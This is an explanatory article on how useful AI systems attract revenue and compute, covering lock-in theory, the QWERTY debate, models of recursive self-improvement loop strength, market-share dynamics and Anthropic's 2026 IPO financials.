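# How useful AI systems gain further deployment and computing power

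## What the feedback loop is and the economics behind it

When people find an artificial intelligence (AI) system useful, they use it more and pay its maker more. The maker and its investors spend much of that money on computing power, which lets the company serve more users and build a better successor, which in turn attracts more use. This is a reinforcing loop, in which an increase in one quantity leads to a further increase in the same quantity. The AI industry also has balancing loops, in which an increase in a quantity leads to effects that limit it. For example, heavy demand for AI chips raises their price, and the higher price holds demand down.

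Self-reinforcing growth does not necessarily make a company hard to displace, and a company can be almost impossible to displace years after it stopped growing. The economics of the feedback loop therefore has two parts, one about growth and one about competition.

### One pass round the loop

The American company Anthropic sells AI models called Claude. In early 2025 it released Claude Code, a tool programmers use to have Claude write and fix software. Anthropic's revenue grew about thirtyfold, from $376 million in the quarter of that release to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Claude Code did not earn all of that, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office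 work. Employers presumably paid for the tool because it saved their programmers time, though revenue doesn't measure how much time it saved.

Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure also rose, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27 percent of the 2026 sum went to serving customers. Most of the rest paid for building new models, research and the company's own use of Claude. In September 2026, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, by Anthropic's figures. In November, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one newer model. A cheaper or more capable model is worth using for more jobs, which starts the loop again.

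Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so it has to act on a forecast of revenue. In the first half of 2025 its computing bill was twice its revenue of $1.16 billion, so investors paid for much of its early expansion. It still relies on them. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, while it prepared a share sale and private placement that it expected to raise $84.6 billion, as reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). To recoup spending on this scale, the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Expected revenue can thus drive the loop before actual revenue arrives, and the loop can stall if those expectations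 are disappointed.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its business in the same terms. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote of a "flywheel" in which computing power improves models, better models widen adoption, and the revenue from adoption pays for more computing power. She reported that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Both roughly tripled each year, but this does not show which drove the other, and investors' enthusiasm could have driven both. OpenAI and Anthropic both report shortages of computing power, which is somewhat better evidence that computing power drives revenue. Friar believes that more capacity would have brought faster adoption, and Anthropic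 told investors that customer demand exceeds the computing power it has.

Economists measure each link in a feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. The product of all the elasticities in the loop is the loop strength. It measures how much of an initial increase comes back after one pass, and therefore whether growth sustains itself or fades.

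### Compute, tokens and how companies sell models

"Compute" is the industry's term for the computing power used to train, study or run AI systems. Different people measure it in operations, chips, electrical power or money. A model consists of an architecture, which is the design of its computation, and weights, which are a very large set of numbers. Training sets the weights from data. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Training and inference compete for the same machines. Anthropic, for example, treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides it.

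A model reads and writes tokens, small units of text, code or images, and many customers pay by the token. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists prices for two of the company's models as of the end of July 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra cost $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20 after an 80 percent price cut. Suppose a programmer's request requires a model to read 50,000 tokens of existing code and write 5,000 new ones. The job costs 16 cents on Terra, 10 for reading and 6 for writing, and 1.6 cents on Luna. If Luna needs many attempts where Terra needs one, some of the saving disappears, so OpenAI argues that customers should look at the cost of a successful outcome.

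Besides charging for metered use, AI companies sell subscriptions to individuals and workplaces, and OpenAI runs a free tier supported by advertising. Cloud companies also resell models. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, so it may spread widely without its developer earning anything from the use. This breaks the link from use to revenue, but other links in the feedback loop remain.

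### In what sense a system expands its own deployment

An AI system "expands its own" deployment in the sense that its usefulness is one cause of its further use. People and firms usually make the decisions involved, as when a programmer picks a tool, a finance department approves the bill, or a board signs for a data centre. The system need not intend or represent its own spread. A good variety of wheat spreads across a region in the same way, because farmers keep replanting it.

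AI does some of the work in parts of the loop. OpenAI's technical teams used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to help optimise the software that serves customers, and serving costs fell by 20 percent. Friar (2026) wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps) for every workday of human labour. By her account, people still set the research priorities and judge the results. If an agent chose which model or software to use for a job, that link in the loop would no longer depend on a person's decision. Even then, the agent could favour a product without aiming to spread it.

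### Four things that could become entrenched

Entrenchment, or lock-in, means holding a position that a better or cheaper rival cannot take within a reasonable time. Claims about entrenchment in AI often leave out what is entrenched. It could be a model version, meaning one particular set of weights, such as Opus 5. It could also be a company, a small group of companies that together keep everyone else out, or an architecture such as the transformer, which most current language models use.

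Evidence about a model version, a company, a group of companies or an architecture may not apply to the others. If Anthropic's customers move to a new model version within weeks, the old version had no hold on them, but the company may be as strong as before or stronger. When a customer drops Claude Code for Codex, OpenAI's competing tool, Anthropic loses ground, but a group that contains both companies loses nothing. The companies in that group are also closely tied. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. An architecture could outlast every company now using it if new companies build on the same design. Switching model versions may only require a user to change one setting, whereas switching architectures could require the industry to rework chips, software and skills tuned to the old design.

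### Increasing returns, network effects and switching costs

In much of economics, returns diminish. For example, each extra tonne of coal comes from a poorer seam and costs more to dig, so no single mine takes the whole market. Under increasing returns, each additional adopter makes a product cheaper or better for the next one. W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute recounts that the economist Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", though Marshall could not predict from the theory which firm that would be.

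Increasing returns can come from the supply side, when a producer spreads a fixed cost over more sales or learns by doing. They can also come from the demand side through network effects, when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Path Dependence*, an overview of the economic history, gives the example of railway gauges, where a railway gains more from a given track width when more of its connecting lines use the same width. Direct network effects like this seem weak for chatbots, whose answers don't improve just because more people have accounts. In AI, the returns to adoption come mostly from money for compute, feedback from users and the tools that other firms build around a popular model.

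A switching cost is whatever a user must spend or give up to move from one system to another. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* sets out the rule that users stay with an old technology unless the discounted value of the gain from a new one exceeds that cost. Suppose a rival system would save a firm $30,000 a year for two years, and the firm discounts future money at 10 percent a year. The gain is worth about $52,000 today, so the firm stays if moving costs $60,000. The firm is right to stay, because the cost of moving is real. Staying is wasteful when the gain depends on other people's choices, so that everyone would be better off moving together but nobody gains by going first. Multihoming, the use of two or more competing systems at once, weakens both obstacles, since a firm that already runs a second system can shift work to it gradually.

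An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of past events as well as on tastes and costs. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) separates a weak version of this idea, that the past influences the future, from a strong version, that the past can lock people into choices that are no longer appropriate. The weak version is hard to dispute, and most of the debate has been about the strong one.

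### Arthur's model of adoption

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how the strong version could come about even when every buyer chooses sensibly. In the model in his paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), buyers choose between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. In a version with made-up numbers, two technologies, A and B, compete for two equally common types of user, who arrive one at a time in random order and choose once. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. The number of users who have chosen A so far is *a*, and the number who have chosen B is *b*.

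| | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| User who leans to A | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| User who leans to B | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

At first, users follow their own taste. A user who prefers B will choose A only if 8 + 0.1*a* is greater than 10 + 0.1*b*, or *a* − *b* is greater than 20. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, both types of user choose A, and every new choice widens the lead. The same happens with B if it leads by more than 20.

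Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. The lead is certain to reach 21 in one direction or the other eventually, which takes an average of 21², or 441, arrivals. Which technology wins depends on the luck of who arrives when. A lead of 10 already gives A a 74 percent chance of winning (31 in 42). If A locks in after exactly 441 adopters, it has 231 of them, or just 52 percent, and B has 210. By the ten-thousandth adopter, A's share is about 98 percent, though nothing about the two technologies or the users' tastes has changed.

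*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, lists four properties of such markets, and the numbers above illustrate all of them. One is that the winner cannot be predicted from tastes and costs alone. Another is that small events do not average out. Without the 0.1 they would, and the shares would settle near half each. A third is that the outcome is inflexible. At the start, a subsidy of slightly more than 2 per buyer would have sent everyone to B, but once A leads by 200, the subsidy must exceed 18 to win back the users who lean to B, and 22 to win the others.

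The last property is that the outcome can be inefficient. Suppose A has 1,000 adopters and B a handful, so that A is now worth 110 to one type of user and 108 to the other. A new technology, C, then arrives, worth 50 to everybody plus the same 0.1 per adopter. Nobody chooses it, because A is worth more. But if C had been available from the start, the first thousand users would have chosen it, and it would now be worth 150. Arthur found that rational expectations about what later users will choose can strengthen the tendency to lock in, so foresight does not necessarily help.

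These results depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI. If adoption can add at most 1.5 to either technology, the gap never reaches 2 and each type of user keeps its own favourite. If rivals copy most of what a leader learns, so that each adopter of either technology also adds 0.08 to the other, the lead needed for lock-in rises from 20 adopters to 100, and the average wait for lock-in rises from 441 adopters to about 10,000. The model also assumes that users never reconsider, whereas a customer who pays by the token can choose again every month.

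### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known real case is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in his 1985 article *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. Few people adopted August Dvorak's rival layout of the 1930s, although David cited US Navy tests in which faster typing on it soon repaid the cost of retraining. He concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardise too early on the wrong system.

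Five years later, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis denied in *The Fable of the Keys* that QWERTY was the wrong system. They reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboard designs, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Three of the ergonomic studies they cited did find Dvorak faster on average, by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent, but gains that small might well not justify retraining. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a failure. For Liebowitz and Margolis, there must be a better alternative whose benefits exceed the cost of switching, and they hold that such cases are rarely shown.

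Laboratory evidence favors their view. In 2009 Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran market experiments to see how often participants would stick with an inferior product, and found no case of it. In a passage quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they judged the problem to be largely a theorists' worry because they had found so few examples in the laboratory or outside it. However, experimental markets are small and brief, and their participants don't have a decade of habits or equipment to give up.

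Later work on the keyboard suggests that history did decide the QWERTY standard, as David claimed, but that QWERTY is a poor example of history choosing an inferior one. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic search experiments to examine the layout's origins, and strongly supported David and Arthur's view that particular historical circumstances shaped it (path dependence). But Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, treat its supposed inefficiency as a misconception. Inferior technologies may still have won in other cases, but this may be hard to prove because the losing technology never received the improvements that wide use would have brought. A comparison made afterwards, like that between A at 110 and C at 50, is therefore biased towards the winner.

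A large market share does not prove that an AI product is entrenched. In Arthur's model, a technology can be locked in with a 52 percent share. In practice, a product can hold most of a market because it is the best one available, then lose that market when something better appears. Claude Code was an early leader in automated programming, and Meta and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology. By October 2026, both companies were pushing their staff towards tools developed in-house, and daily use of Codex had risen tenfold since early August. Anthropic's revenue still grew from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $16.8 billion in the third. These figures do not show whether rivals could take Anthropic's position. That would require evidence on who switches when a better or cheaper system arrives, how long they take and what it costs them.

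## When a loop sustains itself and when it fades

Suppose a company makes its AI model 1 percent better, and the extra use, revenue and compute that follow make it another 0.5 percent better. That gain leads to one of 0.25 percent, and so on, so the gains fade and their total approaches 2 percent. If each gain instead led to one 1.1 times as large, the gains would keep growing. The ratio of each gain to the one before is called the loop strength, and the gains fade if it is below 1 and grow if it is above.

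An AI company has several such loops, which share parts because the same revenue can buy chips for training, chips for experiments, and data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a condition that covers all of them together. They focus mainly on AI that speeds up AI research, but their model also includes the loop through customers' money.

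### How the links combine

The model has seven main quantities.

| Symbol | Quantity |
|---|---|
| C | Capability of the AI models |
| A | Algorithmic efficiency: the less compute it takes to train a model of a given capability, the higher A is |
| Y | Output, meaning either a whole economy's output or one company's revenue |
| T | Compute for training |
| D | Data |
| E | Compute for research experiments |
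| K | Compute for running AI models that do research (research inference) |

Human researchers contribute too, but their number is held fixed in the model to test whether the loops can keep going without more researchers. Ȧ is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves. That rate has been high. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

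e(Y,C) is the elasticity of output with respect to capability. Suppose it is 2 for some company, so that a 1 percent better model brings in 2 percent more revenue. If each extra 1 percent of revenue buys 1 percent more training compute, and each extra 1 percent of compute improves the model by 0.2 percent, then the original 1 percent improvement leads to a further 2 × 1 × 0.2, or 0.4 percent. The strengths multiply because each link acts on the change produced by the one before it. Now suppose the same revenue also pays for data that improve the model by another 0.2 percent. The two loops together then improve the model by 0.6 percent, because the effects of separate loops on the same quantity add up. If one link has zero strength, any loop that includes it contributes nothing, but the other loops still contribute as before.

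With compute and data held fixed, only two loops remain. In the core research loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The other loop runs from algorithmic efficiency straight back to its own improvement, because past discoveries can make the next one easier or harder. Economists have found its strength, e(Ȧ,A), to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where progress has needed ever more researchers. Algorithmic efficiency accelerates without outside help if

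e(Ȧ,A) + e(Ȧ,C) × e(C,A) > 1.

When the total elasticity is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as efficiency rises. At exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. Below 1, the loop fades, meaning that its growth rate falls even though efficiency still rises. For example, Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a total elasticity of one half produces quadratic growth. A quantity that goes from 1 to 4 to 9 to 16 in equal steps of time is growing quadratically, and its growth rate drops from 300 percent to 125 percent to 78 percent.

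### The condition once money is included

Better models also bring in more revenue, which pays for compute and data. In the full model, the loops sustain an acceleration when three terms add up to more than 1.

The first term is the core research loop. In the second, money buys training compute and data, which improve the models directly, so this loop could run even if nobody found a better algorithm. In the third, money buys compute for experiments and for AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms and so to better models. The formulas are in the table below, with values invented for illustration.

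| Term | Calculation | Strength | Strength if e(Y,C) is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core research loop: e(Ȧ,C) × e(C,A) ÷ [1 − e(Ȧ,A)] | 0.15 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Money for training compute and data: e(Y,C) × [e(C,T) + e(C,D)] | 1 × (0.4 + 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Money for research compute: e(C,A) × e(Y,C) × [e(Ȧ,E) + e(Ȧ,K)] ÷ [1 − e(Ȧ,A)] | 0.4 × 1 × (0.3 + 0.2) ÷ 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Sum | | 1.12 | 0.62 |

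The divisor 1 − e(Ȧ,A) accounts for how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. Here it is 0.5, so a lasting 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 2 percent. If discoveries got harder much faster, the divisor might be 2, and the same increase would raise efficiency by only half a percent.

None of the three loops in the example could sustain itself alone, and the research loop is very weak, but their combined strength passes the threshold. If customers responded half as strongly to better models, the sum would fall to 0.62, which is below the threshold, even though the research loop would be as strong as before. Customers might respond this weakly if the models already did most of what they wanted, or if the models improved at things customers don't pay for.

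At 0.62 the company can still grow fast if something outside the loops keeps adding to its capability, such as hiring more researchers every year. In this model, the loops multiply the steady growth in capability that hiring alone would bring by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.62), or about 2.6. If hiring stopped, growth would gradually slow. An observer therefore can't tell from rapid growth which side of the threshold a company is on. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion with a different model, based on the ratio between how much a gain in capability raises research productivity and how much harder the next gain has become. Extra money, compute or staff can speed up progress in his basic model without changing that ratio. In one of his illustrative simulations, the ratio stays below 1 throughout, but feedback still makes a very high level of capability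 arrive in year 74 instead of year 96.

Cunningham and colleagues make several assumptions to get three terms that add up. The direct loop from algorithmic efficiency to its own improvement and the second term must each be weaker than 1, since either could otherwise sustain an acceleration alone. They also assume that money turns into compute and data one for one, so 1 percent more output raises the rate at which each stock grows by 1 percent. If 1 percent more revenue bought only 0.5 percent more compute and data, because chip prices rose or power was short, both money terms in the example would halve and the sum would again be 0.62. The link could also be stronger than one for one, for example if investors respond to rising revenue by putting in even more of their own money.

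The assumption is easier to accept for one company than for the industry. A company that earns more can buy more chips at roughly the going price, but if every company earns more and tries to do the same, the price rises. A company's revenue may also respond more strongly to a better model than the industry's does, because some of the extra sales come from rivals. Those gains cancel when all the rivals improve together. So a sum above 1 for one company, calculated as if its competitors stay the same, does not show that the industry has passed the threshold.

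### How strong the research loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues try to roughly calibrate the core research loop, leaving money out. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive versions of Anthropic's model.

The historical relation between compute and scores suggests that one more point takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency and research inputs are both estimated to have roughly tripled each year, so 15 percent more efficiency takes about 15 percent more research effort. For one point to lead to another, the first must make research about 15 percent more productive.

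The best estimate of the actual gain is about 9 percent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain from using Claude. Sixteen successive gains of 9 percent multiply to about four. A gain of 9 percent per point gives the core loop a strength of about 0.56. If that is right, the two money terms would have to add only another 0.44 to reach the threshold, but nobody has yet measured the five further elasticities those terms require.

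The 9 percent is probably too high for the period it covers. The fourfold gain is the engineers' estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. It comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and concerns tasks that people do, which are only part of research. In a separate survey by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling spread over the same 16 points is about 4 percent per point.

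The threshold is just as uncertain. Estimates of yearly progress in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold, for the whole training process. Using tenfold in the same formula, with research inputs still tripling, lowers the threshold from 15 percent to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9. Using 2.5-fold, an estimate for the first stage at the largest scale, raises it to about 18 percent. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more optimistic, arguing that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so a fully automated research loop could speed up even on fixed computing power. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that such estimates infer the strength of a future loop from past growth rates. Limits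 on how much research can run in parallel could delay the result, because a thousand AI researchers working at once may not achieve what one could in a thousand times as long.

There is better evidence that the loop is getting stronger than there is for any particular estimate of its strength. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, against 50 percent for the models of 2025. The 9 percent figure is an average over about a year and a half, so the newest models could be adding more per point than that. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, but they do not rule out that it soon will be.

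### The general result

The three-term sum is a special case of the method in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which allows any number of research fields to help one another and to draw on the output they all contribute to. The method uses a grid that records how strongly a 1 percent rise in each accumulating quantity speeds up the growth of every other. The whole system accelerates if the grid's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which each pass through the grid multiplies an increase, once the increase has spread across the quantities in steady proportions. For the invented values above, it is 1.07 before the response of revenue falls by half and 0.80 afterwards.

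The general method is useful when two fields help each other without sharing a single loop. Suppose a push in either software research or chip research produces a further push 0.7 times as large in the same field and 0.4 times as large in the other. Neither field can sustain itself alone, since 0.7 is below 1, but equal pushes in both produce further pushes 1.1 times as large (0.7 + 0.4). World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a version of the condition for the whole economy, in which each dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

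In a simple simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research, and just 5 percent of the work in other fields, led to a "singularity" within six years. A singularity here means growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Bottlenecks did not prevent it as long as the automation of tasks advanced fast enough. The result also depends heavily on the full automation of software research, which has not happened.

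Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds of 50 percent that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, 65 percent for the chip technology loop and 80 percent for the chip production loop. These odds are judgements rather than measurements. The chip production loop has the best odds, but it is likely to be slow because it involves building physical things.

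### Delays

A loop's strength measures how much of a push returns, but not how long one pass takes, which Ord calls the generation time. He estimates seconds for an AI system that rewrites the software tools around it, months for better training methods, and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. The loop through revenue is fairly slow, because a company has to order computing capacity a year or more before it can use it to train a model and sell the result.

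In Burtsev's model, a delay limits how fast a push can grow but does not change whether it grows or fades. If each pass through a loop multiplies the push by 1.1, the push doubles after a little over seven passes. That takes about 11 years if a pass lasts 18 months, and less than two years if it lasts three months. Cunningham and colleagues left the money loops out of their calibration partly because they expect those loops to be slower. A research loop just below the threshold could therefore matter more over the next two years than a money loop just above it. A loop that has just passed the threshold also looks much like ordinary growth for some time.

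Delays also make singularities much harder to reach. Models like that of Davidson and colleagues treat feedback as continuous, so growth can compound infinitely often in a finite time. Ord shows that if each pass through the loop must take at least some minimum time, a singularity is impossible, however much each pass adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential while the passes get shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, he thinks it plausible that growth would settle into a very fast exponential and later level off. The six-year figure could therefore still indicate when growth becomes very fast, but it isn't a date for infinite progress.

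### Links that weaken as the loop runs

Elasticities describe the response to a small change at one moment, and they can fall as the loop runs. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each take 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 to 55, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement cuts it to 50.5, a gain of only 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which the loop passes the threshold for a while, then drops back below it until AI starts to improve the first step as well. A spurt also ends near a natural limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

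METR observed something similar when it set AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers use for practice and competition. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run on one task, so it may not hold for newer agents or other kinds of research.

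The link from capability to revenue can also weaken because AI may improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster. Those skills help AI research directly, but many customers need skills that are harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which contribute to the research loop, from broad ones, which produce economic output. If only the narrow ones accelerated, a company's models could improve rapidly at research while its sales grew no faster than before. The research loop might continue, but the loops that pay for chips would weaken.

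Links in the loop can also get stronger. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In Burtsev's model, each period of self-amplification eventually ends as gains get harder, but a new architecture or training method can make easier gains available and start another period.

### A growing market and a growing share

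Loop strength determines whether growth sustains itself, but not which company gets the growth. If all rivals grow at the same rate, their market shares stay the same however strong the loop is. Suppose one company has 60 percent of a market, its only rival has 40 percent, and both double their sales every year. After five years each sells 32 times as much as before, and the shares are still 60 and 40 percent.

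A leader's market share grows only if being ahead helps the leader more than it helps its rival. This can be represented simply with the odds, which are the leader's share divided by the rival's. If the leader has 60 percent of the market, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Each round, such as one generation of AI models, raises the odds to some power k. The shares stay the same when k is 1, the lead widens when k is above 1, and the rival catches up when k is below 1.

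| Rounds | Leader's share, k = 0.8 | Leader's share, k = 1 | Leader's share, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| 5 | 53% | 60% | 73% |
| 10 | 51% | 60% | 92% |

If the whole market doubles in each round, after five rounds at k = 1.2 the rival's share has fallen from 40 percent to 27 percent, but its sales have grown 21-fold. At k = 0.8, the leader has lost most of its lead, but its sales have grown 28-fold. Neither company would seem to be in trouble from its accounts, so fast growth is very weak evidence about whether a company is becoming harder to displace.

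The value of k depends largely on how much of each gain stays with the company that made it. At one extreme, each company funds itself entirely from its own revenue and learns nothing from its rivals. Loop strength then affects shares. If a company is 1.5 times as far along as its rival, its growth rate is about 8 percent higher than the rival's with a total elasticity of 1.2, and about 8 percent lower with an elasticity of 0.8. At the other extreme, every improvement spreads to everyone at once and no lead can last.

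Burtsev's model covers the cases in between by treating each laboratory as part of a network in which improvements pass from one to another. Suppose there are two laboratories, and use the same numbers as for software and chips above, so that an improvement at either one produces 0.7 times as much further progress there and 0.4 times as much at the other. If the first laboratory makes a discovery worth 10 percent, the next cycle brings it a further gain of 7 percent and brings the other a gain of 4 percent. In the cycle after that, the gains are 6.5 and 5.6 percent. The combined gain rises from 10 to 11 to 12.1 percent, so progress across the field sustains itself, although neither laboratory could sustain it alone. The difference between their gains shrinks from 10 to 3 to 0.9 percentage points, so a discovery can speed up a whole industry while giving its discoverer almost no lasting advantage.

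Acceleration can still widen a lead for a while, and Ord warns that it would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path exactly six months behind. If capability, on some scale, triples each year, the leader is 1.7 times as capable as the rival. If it grows tenfold each year, the leader is 3.2 times as capable, though the rival is still six months behind. When growth slows, the gap narrows again. The leader could become entrenched in this way only if it used the period of rapid growth to gain a lasting advantage, such as long contracts or control of scarce chips.

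A k above 1 is not enough to entrench the leader either. Suppose the leader has 60 percent and k is 1.2, but the rival releases a better model that cuts the leader's odds in half, from 1.5 to 0.75. The leader's share drops to 43 percent and, with the same k, keeps falling to 33 percent over the next five rounds. If the leader had already reached 92 percent, the same release would have cut its share only to 86 percent, and its lead would then have started to widen again. As in Arthur's model of adoption, the outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is when the better product arrives.

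Recent data suggest that k has been below 1 for model quality. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, used results from LM Arena, where people choose between the answers of competing models, and usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. They found that developers improved more in the categories where they lagged. The group of models near the top became more crowded, and usage became more spread out among developers, though companies kept particular strengths. Diminishing returns can produce this pattern, since a company that is behind still has the easier improvements to make. But OpenRouter's customers can easily change models, so their behaviour probably understates k for customers who have built their work around one company's tools.

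## How revenue and investment become computing power

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the prospectus the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. With its November amendments, it gives enough detail to trace money from customers' bills to working chips. Revenue and compute have both grown quickly, but they are only loosely linked because Anthropic orders most of its compute long before it needs it.

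### From useful work to revenue

A business pays for an AI system when it expects the work to be worth more than the system costs. Anthropic's prospectus includes case studies of customers. Cabot Wealth (2026), an investment newsletter, finds them impressive for software and the life sciences but weak elsewhere. At Salesforce, effective output per developer rose 151 percent in a year. PayPal's sales staff saved an average of 45 minutes a week each, or about three hours a month. If an hour of labour costs $50, that time is worth $150 a month, which could justify a modest subscription but not heavy use. Anthropic chose the examples, so typical customers may gain less.

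More than 11,900 Anthropic customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Much of the growth comes from existing customers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains. The $900 accounts for customers who cut back or left. Third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it was a year earlier. If the two figures cover comparable periods, customers from a year ago bring in roughly three-quarters of today's revenue.

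This revenue is easy to lose. Five customers provided about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can reduce their spending at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, 2026). Some of the sales may also help Anthropic's rivals. The company estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These customers probably include other AI laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers (Mint, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, 2026).

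### Revenue and compute, quarter by quarter

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, while its spending on compute nearly quadrupled. The quarterly figures below come from company numbers reported by Tom's Hardware, CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) and the newsletter thezvi. Several were calculated by subtracting one cumulative total from another.

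| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Compute and infrastructure, $ billion | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | $0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | about 2.1 | about 2.9 | about $0.70 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $1.72 |

Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute had risen fivefold by the second quarter of 2026. Compute spending grew more slowly than demand because the company had already bought most of the capacity. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 47 percent but compute spending grew by 77 percent, so the ratio fell. Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of short-term compute, about half of the quarter's total, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Mainly because of these purchases and $2 billion in non-cash charges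 from a donation programme, it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

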